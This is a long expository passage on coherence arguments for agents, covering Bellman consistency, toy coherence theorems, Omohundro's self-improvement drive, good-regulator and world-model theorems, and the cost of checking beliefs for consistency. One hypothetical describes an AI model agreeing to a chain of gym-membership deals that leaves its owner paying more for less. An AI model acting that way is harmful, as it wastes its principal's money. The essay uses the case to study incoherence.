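An agent that plans ahead can store values in the same way. In Wentworth's example, a player has a whole number between 0 and 99 and ten turns in which to change it. On each turn she chooses one of four operations:

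- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

Only the final number earns points, and some numbers earn more than others. The value of a number at a given turn is the best score that the player can still reach from it. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so if V₅ and V₆ are the values at turns 5 and 6,

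V₅(23) = the largest of V₆(23), V₆(25), V₆(22) and V₆(70).

This is an instance of the Bellman condition, which requires the value of a state to equal that of the best state the agent can reach next. If the player has stored values of 60, 75, 40 and 90 for the four numbers on the right, her value for 23 should be 90. If it is 80, her values are incoherent.

The condition is the same however the game awards its points, so an observer can find the error without knowing what the player is trying to achieve. If every stored value passes the check and the values at the end match the points, the player gets the best possible score by moving to the most valuable number on each turn.

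A failed check only sometimes leads to a worse choice. Suppose that on turn 4 the player can move either to 23, which she wrongly values at 80, or to a number she correctly values at 85. She will choose the second and give up the chance of 90. If the alternative were worth 70, she would choose 23 anyway, and her mistake would make no difference.

### A small theorem about choices

An observer usually sees a system's choices and not its stored values. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, therefore prove a result about choices alone. They assume that:

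- the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state;
- the agent's action depends only on the time and the current state, so it has no separate memory;
- only the state at some fixed final time has any value.

They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states are equally valuable, and they identify these policies.

A robot in a house with three rooms illustrates the proof. It gets one move, in which it can go to any room or stay where it is, and only its final room matters. Suppose its policy is always to stay put. If that policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because the robot could have moved to the hall when it started in the kitchen. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because the robot could have moved to the kitchen when it started in the hall. The two rooms must therefore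 be equally good, and the same reasoning applies to the garden room. Since the policy is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, it can't be the best way to satisfy a preference for one room over another.

If a policy sometimes ends in X when it could have reached Y, and sometimes ends in Y when it could have reached X, then X and Y must have the same value. A policy fails exactly when a chain of such equalities connects all the final states.

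Nobody tries to exploit the robot, so the theorem answers the objection that coherence matters only to people who face bookmakers or scheming deans. But it rules out very few policies here. The robot has three possible moves from each of three rooms, which makes 27 policies. The only failures are the 6 in which no two starting rooms lead to the same destination. With ten rooms, about 0.04% of policies fail. Some of the policies that pass hardly look purposeful. For example, a robot that stays in the kitchen or garden room if it starts there, but moves from the hall to the kitchen, passes because it might want to be anywhere but the hall.

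As with the sunburnt traveller, the result also depends on how we describe the states. If the robot keeps a diary of where it has been and we count the diary as part of the state, it can never reach the same final state from two starting points, so its choices never conflict and all 27 policies pass. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* made a similar point about environments with only one path between any two states.

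Wentworth and Lorell accept that any policy is optimal for some set of rewards if rewards for earlier steps are allowed. But they think Shah's observation misses the point, because the interesting question is whether a system maximizes utility over particular things, such as states far in the future. They expect their result to hold approximately for agents that are approximately optimal. This seems right, because if a policy always comes within a small margin of the best, contradictory choices show that two outcomes are nearly equal in value. A more serious limitation is that their proof doesn't work when the agent is uncertain what state it is in.

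A reader commenting on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to care about such outcomes. The theorem assumes that it does, so it can't be used to show why. The theorem doesn't cover a person who wants to be out of debt in ten years but also wants to act honourably every day until then, and it is hard to see why an advanced system could not have a similar mix of goals. Any answer would have to come from how systems arise.

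### Would a system repair its own inconsistencies?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro thought that advanced systems would make themselves coherent. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement leads systems to converge on a design based on von Neumann's theory of rational choice. Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems of any design will tend to do this unless something counteracts the tendency.

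He argues that a system with goals has reason to improve itself, and that it must first work out what it wants. In a talk published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. The program needs some way to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function would provide one. Without consistent preferences, it would waste resources. Arbital quotes his example of a passenger who keeps paying for taxis because her preferences among three cities form a cycle.

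Omohundro assumes from the start that the system has goals, as Shah points out, so the argument doesn't apply to the twitching robot. Some writers also doubt that a system with goals would want to change itself, among them Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. And *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, objects that a theorem about which agents are exploitable doesn't imply that an exploitable agent will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, lists what else has to be true if the agent is to reform without outside help:

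- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- It treats the loss as a reason to become more coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Grace doubts whether an agent should treat the loss as such a reason. Suppose Dora is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She can pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. She has lost a dollar, but she considered both trades fair, so by those preferences she is no worse off. She might conclude that she should settle on one price for apples, or equally that a dollar doesn't matter, and then be willing to give away another. The example leaves open whether she has more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

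Her preferences together support both conclusions, so they don't settle the question. In practice she would surely be more confident that $10 is better than $9 than that an apple is worth exactly $2, and would give up the preference she was less sure of. That is a good reason to reform, but it comes from the strength of one of her preferences, not from the inconsistency itself. Similarly, the hospital administrator who turned down the dialysis machines has no doubt that he wants to save lives, so he can see at once which way to change his spending. The taxi passenger, however, may hold her three preferences between cities equally firmly. If she also cares about money, she has a reason to stop going round in circles, but no reason to drop any particular one of the three.

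Omohundro's argument is therefore plausible for a system that already has fairly definite goals and wastes resources through minor inconsistencies, but much weaker for a system whose basic aims conflict.

### A force towards goals

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's objection proves less than people think. Any behaviour is possible for a coherent agent, but some behaviours may be more likely than others. An agent may also be incoherent even if an observer can make sense of what it does, because its actual preferences may differ from the ones the observer has invented for it.

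She describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple in it agree. In the same way, a creature that twitches because it has conflicting urges may stop twitching when it resolves them, even though its twitching maximizes some utility function.

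Her more realistic case is an AI assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then saves $1 by switching to an evenings-only membership. Its owner now pays $6 for less than he could have had for $5. The assistant might have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and merely weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

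Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal. It will then waste less effort, as a company does when it stops appointing new chief executives who reverse every policy. She thinks few agents would change themselves into something like the twitching robot.

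She presents these as guesses, and they are reasonable ones. They depend on preferences that exist apart from behaviour, and she admits that it isn't clear what in an agent counts as such a preference. She also assumes, for the sake of argument, that an incoherent agent has reason to become coherent, though she notes that this isn't obvious. People do notice conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them, which gives the assumption some support. But the pressure towards coherence may be weak, since, as Grace points out, people still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

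### Pressure from makers and rivals

Grace mentions two other pressures towards coherence, neither of which depends on Dora having a reason to change. Designers may correct the systems they build, and coherent agents may outcompete and replace incoherent ones.

A system that works against itself usually serves its designers badly, so they have reason to correct it. But they have as much reason to correct a coherent system that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a system consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are consistent, but a designer who values red balls the same every day would still want to change them. Designers select for usefulness to themselves, and this favours coherence only to the extent that they want consistent things.

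*Agency and Coherence*, an online essay that its author labels as speculation, describes how competition might favour coherence. Its example is a population of simple creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes. Some turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others never undo their own work, so they reach any given situation more reliably and will spread if that situation helps them reproduce. Once these coherent creatures are common, those that go in circles are in more danger, because a coherent rival can seek them out and live off them, while an inanimate environment traps them only by chance.

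The essay applies the same idea to training AI systems, quoting an example from Yudkowsky. If a system trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, a training process that rewards having apples will tend to eliminate such behaviour. The training process supplies an outcome that matters, which the toy theorem had to assume. Most systems train alone, so they face less pressure than they would among rivals trying to exploit them.

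Selection favours coherence only if its benefits outweigh the resources it takes. A comment on the essay compares an agent that is always coherent and takes one unit of time per step with an agent that slips on 1% of its steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. If a single slip loses the race, the faster agent wins a race of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 50.5% for 68 steps and just under 50% for 69. The less coherent agent is therefore more likely than not to win any race of up to 68 steps. It may lose much sooner to a rival that can detect and exploit its slips, but only if such a rival has evolved or been built.

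## Must a system that acts well contain a consistent model of its world?

Competition may favour coherence only in some surroundings, but acting well might require it more directly. Coherence here means agreement among a system's beliefs about its surroundings. To act well, a system seems to need some knowledge of what its actions will do, and contradictory knowledge would be a poor guide. Since 1970, engineers and mathematicians have tried to prove that every successful system contains a model of its world, and their theorems also bear on how consistent that model has to be.

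### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that a system that acts well must contain a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. He and Conant claimed to have shown that making a model is a compulsory part of regulation rather than an optional one. They concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

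A greenhouse illustrates what Conant and Ashby proved. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a controller can heat the greenhouse, leave it alone or cool it. The controller makes the right choice on mild and hot days, but on cold days it picks at random between heating and doing nothing. The greenhouse is then comfortable five-sixths of the time and chilly one-sixth of the time. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lower when the outcome is more predictable. Here it is 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the greenhouse is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

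The proof generalizes this. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in ways that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If two responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. So the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same situation in the same way.

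The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that a regulator can meet the theorem's conditions by doing the same thing in every situation. If a greenhouse is so well insulated that it always stays comfortable, the best controller may do nothing, and nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system directly, so it has nothing to infer. Finally, the theorem judges a regulator by how predictable the outcome is, not by whether it is good, so a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F would score perfectly.

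Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but said these were all needlessly complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth suggested that their paper had the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he had seen.

### The internal model principle

Anticipation seems a better sign of a model than regularity, and Conant and Ashby gave a good example. If ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in the cow's brain rises without first falling, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body makes more heat before its blood has cooled. A regulator that responds to the cause of errors can, in principle, remove them completely, unlike one that responds only after an error occurs.

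Control theorists developed a related idea, the internal model principle, in the 1970s. It holds that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, 2025). For example, if a pump keeps the water in a harbour basin at exactly the same level while the tide outside rises and falls, the principle implies that something in the pump's controller must go through a cycle that matches the tide's.

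A model in this sense is a simplified copy that continues to match the original as both change. For example, a twelve-hour clock face is a model of the twenty-four-hour day. It shows 3 at both 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., and an hour after either, it shows 4. The face matches the day at every hour, even though it leaves out the difference between morning and afternoon.

Baltieri and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any such controller as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs change on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the controller observes. They also find one of the principle's usual assumptions hard to justify.

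Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the principle and the good regulator theorem both define a model so loosely that systems without a model count as having one. He argues that a model must make predictions that represent things in the world, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The second condition is hard to establish with any theorem about behaviour, because two systems can behave identically while working differently inside.

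### Intelligence without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that intelligent systems could do without models. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues recount in *General agents contain world models* (2025). A robot that can look again doesn't have to store a description of what it saw, and on Brooks's view all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a continual loop of sensing and acting. Such a robot would also avoid one kind of incoherence, because it would have no stored descriptions that could contradict each other.

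A small cart can steer towards a lamp using only two light sensors, one on each side, each wired to the motor of the opposite wheel. The wheel on the darker side turns faster, so the cart turns towards the nearest lamp. It has no map, no memory and no record of where the lamp is. Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that manage their tasks with apparently no model, and these look like counterexamples to the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.

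However, the cart depends on the lamp being in view. A robot that has to fetch something from another floor can't steer by what it currently senses, and may need some knowledge of the building.

### What an observer can read into a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, including the cart. They did it by changing what counts as having a model. Their example of a regulator is a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. To see how the theorem works, suppose that it follows these rules:

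- Each minute, the room warms by 1 °C if the heater is on and cools by 1 °C if it is off.
- If the temperature is then 24 °C or more, the thermostat switches the heater off. If it is 20 °C or less, the thermostat switches it on. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The good set contains every situation the observer counts as a success, which here means every situation with a temperature from 19 to 25. A regulating set is a group of situations inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. This is a regulating set for the thermostat:

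| Heater | Temperatures in the regulating set (°C) |
|---|---|
| On | 20, 21, 22, 23 |
| Off | 21, 22, 23, 24 |

If the heater is on at 23, the room warms to 24 and the heater goes off, a situation in the second row. If the heater is off at 21, the room cools to 20 and the heater comes on, a situation in the first row.

An observer can now read each row as a belief. When the heater is on, the observer credits the thermostat with believing that the temperature is between 20 and 23. These beliefs have to change as a sensible person's would. After a minute of heating, someone who started with that belief would conclude that the temperature is between 21 and 24. If the sensor then registers at least 24, the only remaining possibility is 24. The thermostat switches the heater off, and the belief that goes with "off" is that the temperature is between 21 and 24. This range includes 24, so the update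 is consistent, although the thermostat has forgotten some of what it could have known. Virgo and colleagues allow forgetting, but not a belief that excludes a possibility the evidence leaves open.

A system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because the beliefs in each state of the system are the environment states paired with that state in the regulating set. The system never leaves this set exactly when the beliefs update consistently. The theorem also applies to an organism that regulates only itself, for example by keeping its body temperature steady, but the beliefs are still about its environment.

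Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its single "belief", that the door is somewhere in the regulating set, never changes. At the other extreme, a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects has beliefs that depend in detail on what she finds. Virgo and colleagues think many interesting systems fall in between, and the cart is probably one of them. It relies heavily on the lamp and the floor, so an observer can find only a meagre model in it.

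The model also depends partly on the observer, as in Dennett's intentional stance. The thermostat has a larger regulating set, with temperatures of 19 to 24 when the heater is on and 20 to 25 when it is off. An observer who uses this set will attribute vaguer beliefs to the thermostat, though its mechanism is the same. The observer also chooses the goal and the boundary between the thermostat and the room. If the same thermostat would work in a caravan, then under the theorem an observer can treat it as having a model of the caravan, even if it has never been in one.

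This makes consistency easy to achieve. If a system regulates successfully, a consistent interpretation of it exists, and an observer whose first interpretation was inconsistent could replace it with a consistent one. Rohin Shah's utility function for the twitching robot was similarly easy to construct. But a thermostat can fail this test. If it switched the heater on above 24 °C and off below 20 °C, the room would leave the good range from any starting point, so there would be no regulating set and no such beliefs. So the theorem connects success with a kind of coherence, but only among beliefs about what is possible. It implies nothing about whether a system's credences add up to 1.

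### Extracting a model from an agent

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked for more from the agent and got more out of it. Their agent has to achieve many different goals, and they show that anyone who can see how it responds to these goals can work out how its environment behaves. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in;
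- the agent can eventually get from any state to any other;
- the probabilities that govern the results of actions never change;
- at least two actions are available, and the agent doesn't choose between actions at random.

The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning its actions depend on the goal it is given as well as on what has happened so far. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. For example, going to the kitchen, switching on the dishwasher and returning to the charger has a depth of 3. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer, and it should choose whichever is more likely to work.

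The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a sticky door is to open when a robot pushes it. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

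- turn left first, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most k times; or
- turn right first, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than k times.

Pushing more skilfully won't help, so the robot can only pick the better bet, and its first turn shows which it picked. The observer repeats the question for every k from 0 to 25. When k is 0, the robot will turn right unless the door hardly ever opens. When k is 25, it must turn left, because the door can't open more than 25 times. The robot switches somewhere in between, and a good robot switches near the middle of the range of likely results. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of the probability that the door opens. The observer can do the same for every action in every state.

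Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The first turn adds one more, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. If the door really opens half the time and the robot's failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between 0.395 and 0.605.

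In this example the bound is loose. When k is 11, the door will open more than 11 times with probability 0.655 and at most 11 times with probability 0.345. A robot that bet on at most 11 openings would succeed only about half as often as it could, well below the required 90%. The same is true of betting on more than 13 openings when k is 13. The robot can bet either way only when k is 12, so the estimate must be 12/25 or 13/25, and the error is 0.02.

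The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that does badly:

| Failure rate | Goal depth | Pushes of the door | Largest possible error if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 201 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 25 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.032 |

The agent in the last row only has to do a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but doing that for every goal of up to 5,001 steps is still demanding.

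Rare events are an exception. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the bound for the first row is about 0.021, or about twice the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without knowing whether an unlikely result is possible.

The result also does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can learn nothing from its choices about the probability of any particular outcome. If all that matters is whether the door opens on the next step, the robot needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling. It will push whether the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. The result therefore does not rule out systems like Brooks's, at least where each step can be judged by its immediate outcome.

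Richens and colleagues tested the method where the theorem doesn't strictly apply, using agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound was useless. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary, though results from a 20-state environment are weak evidence about larger ones.

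### Agents that guess or can't see

Two of the assumptions have since turned out to be unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin to decide between left and right would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference between the bets is large. The estimates are less precise because some of the agent's choices may be due to luck. For the sticky door, with 25 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

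Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Since there is no deadline, the robot can wander at random until it reaches the door and pushes it, and this works as well as any other strategy. It needs knowledge only for the first turn, when it decides which bet to take. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

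Cifuentes further improves the theorem by showing that goals with only two alternatives are enough. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes" has more than 16 million alternatives, one for each sequence of results that would satisfy it. With two alternatives, an optimal robot might, for example, bet that the door will open twice in a row rather than that it will stay shut five times in a row. Then p² must be at least (1 − p)⁵, so p is at least about 0.35. More choices of this kind narrow the range of possible values for p. Using two alternatives makes the theorem more relevant to realistic agents, which are more likely to be good at choosing between two plans than among millions.

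### Does an accurate model have to be consistent?

Savage's theorem assigns credences to an agent whose preferences are coherent, but those credences could be wildly wrong. Richens and colleagues start with an agent that succeeds, without assuming that it is rational, and recover information about the real environment. We can therefore attribute a world model to an agent because it is competent, without first requiring it to satisfy any axioms.

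But the information need not be stored in one place. Suppose 26 clerks control the robot, one for each value of k, and each has memorized a single answer, left or right. None of them knows how likely the door is to open, and they never share their answers. An observer could still work out the probability from the 26 answers. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. By Thobani's standard, then, they have shown that the policy encodes the predictions but not that the agent uses them.

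The clerks can also contradict one another, but only if they do their job badly. If the door opens half the time and their failure rate is 0.9, the clerk for any k from 9 to 15 can bet either on at most k openings or on more than k. One clerk might then bet on at most 10 openings while another bets on more than 14. Nobody could coherently think each bet more likely to win than to lose, because they can't both win. At a failure rate of 0.1, only the clerk for k = 12 can bet either way, so this kind of contradiction can't occur.

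Two estimates that are each within some distance of the truth can't be more than twice that distance apart. An observer can estimate the probability that the door will open, then estimate it again using a different set of goals. If both estimates are within 0.105 of the truth, they differ by at most 0.21. Similarly, separate estimates of the probabilities that the door will open and that it will stay shut must add up to between 0.79 and 1.21. These limits follow from Richens and colleagues' theorem, though their paper doesn't include this calculation.

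So an accurate agent has to be roughly coherent, and deeper goals or a lower failure rate make the requirement stricter, though never exact. Maya's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain add up to 1.2, but they would fall within these limits if the true probability of rain were 0.5. This coherence is a by-product of accuracy, as critics of coherence requirements would expect. The agent's estimates agree because they are all close to the same facts, and the argument does not require the agent to compare them.

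The argument doesn't extend to preferences. The agent is given its goals one at a time, so it never has to rank them. It could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still have circular preferences like Nina's if someone asked it to choose among goals. The argument also doesn't cover everything one might want to know about an environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous things causes the other. It might predict both a room's temperature and the thermometer's reading well without knowing that moving the needle won't warm the room. But Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had shown in 2024 that agents do need causal knowledge if they have to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment.

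Richens and colleagues conclude that any trained general agent must have learned a model of the world. If they are right, behaviour that involves long plans and many different goals requires such a model, and Brooks was wrong to think that no intelligent behaviour does. His advice to designers not to build in a model might still be sound, because through practice a robot could acquire one that is spread across its reflexes.

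### The free energy principle

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's much broader free energy principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were updating beliefs about its surroundings. Friston has even written that an agent is a model of its world, rather than something that has one. If this were true, anything that persists would have a kind of coherence, however well or badly it performed particular tasks.

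Friston's argument relies on a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. The two affect each other only through the blanket. A cell's membrane is a common example. If the system persists, its internal states will tend to be correlated with states outside it, and he argues that we can therefore treat the internal states as encoding beliefs about the external ones.

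Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai argued in 2021 that important steps in the mathematics don't hold without further assumptions. They gave counterexamples to an early version of the central result and concluded that Friston had not justified describing such systems as making inferences. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection about Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s to describe which variables in a model are relevant to which others. They argue that treating a blanket as a real boundary between an organism and the world requires extra assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply.

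Biehl also helped prove the theorem about thermostats and doorstops, which grew partly out of an attempt to understand Friston's argument without its approximations. Virgo and colleagues see a resemblance between the theorem and the argument, since both derive beliefs from the fact that a system stays within certain limits, but they don't know whether there is a precise connection. Under their theorem, a system can at least fail by not regulating anything. Under a principle that covers whatever persists, a muddled animal and a clear-headed one would both have beliefs for as long as they survived, so the principle could not explain what the muddled one was lacking.

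## How much coherence can a system with limited time and memory have?

Accuracy makes a system's beliefs only roughly coherent. To make them exactly coherent, the system would have to find and remove every conflict among them, and the work grows very quickly with the number of beliefs. Christopher Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality doesn't require a system to remove every conflict. In the 1980s he calculated how few beliefs a system could have before even an impossibly fast computer couldn't check them all for conflicts.

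Suppose a woman's beliefs involve 138 simple claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. The most direct way to check whether all her beliefs could be true together is to draw up a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false. Two claims need four rows and three need eight, so 138 need 2¹³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after running for 20 billion years, a common estimate of the universe's age when he wrote, it would not have finished. A more realistic machine that checks a billion billion rows a second would need about 800,000 times the current estimate of the universe's age.

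A truth table is a crude method. Engineers have programs that can often check the consistency of many thousands of claims by ruling out whole blocks of rows at once, but no known method is fast for every set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that checking beliefs for consistency is the same task as the SAT problem, which is NP-hard.

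A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, checking that a given row of the truth table makes all the woman's beliefs true is quick, even if finding the row took a long time. A problem is NP-hard if there is a quick way to turn every problem in NP into a case of it. A quick method for any NP-hard problem would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

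NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a person whose beliefs are mostly like "the bank closes at five" may never face one. Richer kinds of reasoning are harder still. For the standard logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can decide every case, however long it runs.

### Working out coherent credences

A belief network stores credences compactly. It is a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims it directly affects, and a small table of probabilities for each claim. Thirty yes-or-no claims have about a billion combinations of answers, but if each claim depends directly on at most two others, the network needs no more than 120 numbers. Those numbers always determine a single coherent set of credences, so a system that uses a network never has to search its credences for conflicts.

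It still has to calculate the credences, such as how likely a patient is to have pneumonia given a fever and a clear X-ray. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that doing this exactly is NP-hard. The difficulty arises because a network can contain a consistency problem. For example, it can represent each of the woman's 138 simple claims as the toss of a fair coin, and include another claim that is true if the tosses make all her beliefs true and false otherwise. The probability of that claim is above zero exactly when her beliefs are consistent, so a method that always calculated such probabilities quickly would also always check consistency quickly.

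*A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some kinds of network are much easier. In a chain, where each claim depends only on the one before, a system can start at one end and calculate each probability from the last. For networks in general, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard. Whether a system can work out its own credences therefore depends largely on how the claims it considers depend on one another.

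### Coherence as a balance of constraints

Beliefs can also support or compete with one another without any strict logical connection. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, propose a model that covers these looser relations. A thinker divides a set of elements, such as beliefs, into those she accepts and those she rejects. Two elements that fit together, perhaps because one explains the other, have a positive constraint between them, which she satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two that conflict have a negative constraint, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight w, and the coherence of the division is

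W = Σ w(i, j) for positive constraints with i and j on the same side + Σ w(i, j) for negative constraints with i and j on opposite sides

The most coherent division is the one with the highest W.

Suppose Ben comes home to a wet kitchen floor and a stain on the ceiling. A burst pipe would explain both, while a spilled bucket would explain only the floor. That makes three positive constraints, each with a weight of 1. The two explanations compete, so there is a negative constraint between them, with a weight of 2. Ben can see the floor and the stain, so he accepts both, which leaves four options:

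| Burst pipe | Spilled bucket | Weight from explanations | Weight from competition | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reject | Accept | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accept | Accept | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reject | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben should conclude that a pipe has burst. He can't satisfy every constraint, because the bucket would also have explained the floor, but a weight of 4 out of 5 is the most he can satisfy. If the competition had a weight of only 1, accepting both explanations would do just as well, so the answer depends on the weights, which have to come from somewhere else.

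It also depends on what Ben observed. Had he not been committed to accepting the floor and the stain, he could have scored 4 by rejecting them and the pipe and accepting the bucket. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in a textbook chapter on the model, show that reversing every belief always leaves W unchanged. A person who did so would be as coherent as before, even if her new beliefs were false. To avoid this, Thagard and Verbeurgt give observations priority. A thinker can accept them outright, as Ben did, or just give them extra weight, so that she can still reject an observation as mistaken if it conflicts strongly enough with her other beliefs.

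With 100 elements, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to divide them into two groups. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard, because MAX CUT, a problem already known to be NP-hard, is a special case of it. A host who has two tables and wants to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible faces a MAX CUT problem. If each guest is an element and each enmity is a negative constraint with a weight of 1, the best seating plan is the most coherent division. A fast way to maximize coherence would therefore solve every seating problem of this kind quickly.

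One shortcut is to consider elements one at a time and accept or reject each, depending on which adds more weight, and to reject it if there is a tie. If Ben thinks of the pipe first, he accepts it and then rejects the bucket. If he thinks of the bucket first, he accepts it because it explains the floor. Accepting the pipe would then add 2 for what it explains, and rejecting it would add 2 because it competes with the bucket. Since this is a tie, he rejects the pipe and ends up with a W of 3. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention may sometimes reason like this, though they had no experiments to show it.

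One better method is guaranteed to reach at least 87.8% of the highest possible W. Another, which imitates a network of neurons, has no guarantee, but Thagard and Verbeurgt report that it quickly settled cases from law and the history of science with more than 150 propositions.

But Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a division can have nearly the highest W and still accept very different beliefs from the best division. Suppose one theory explains 50 observations, its rival explains 49, and the rivalry between them has a weight of 100. Accepting the first theory scores 150 and accepting the second scores 149. A thinker who chooses the second comes within 1% of the best score but has the opposite opinion of both theories. No fast method can guarantee that a thinker's opinions will differ from the most coherent ones on only a few points, unless every problem in NP has a fast method.

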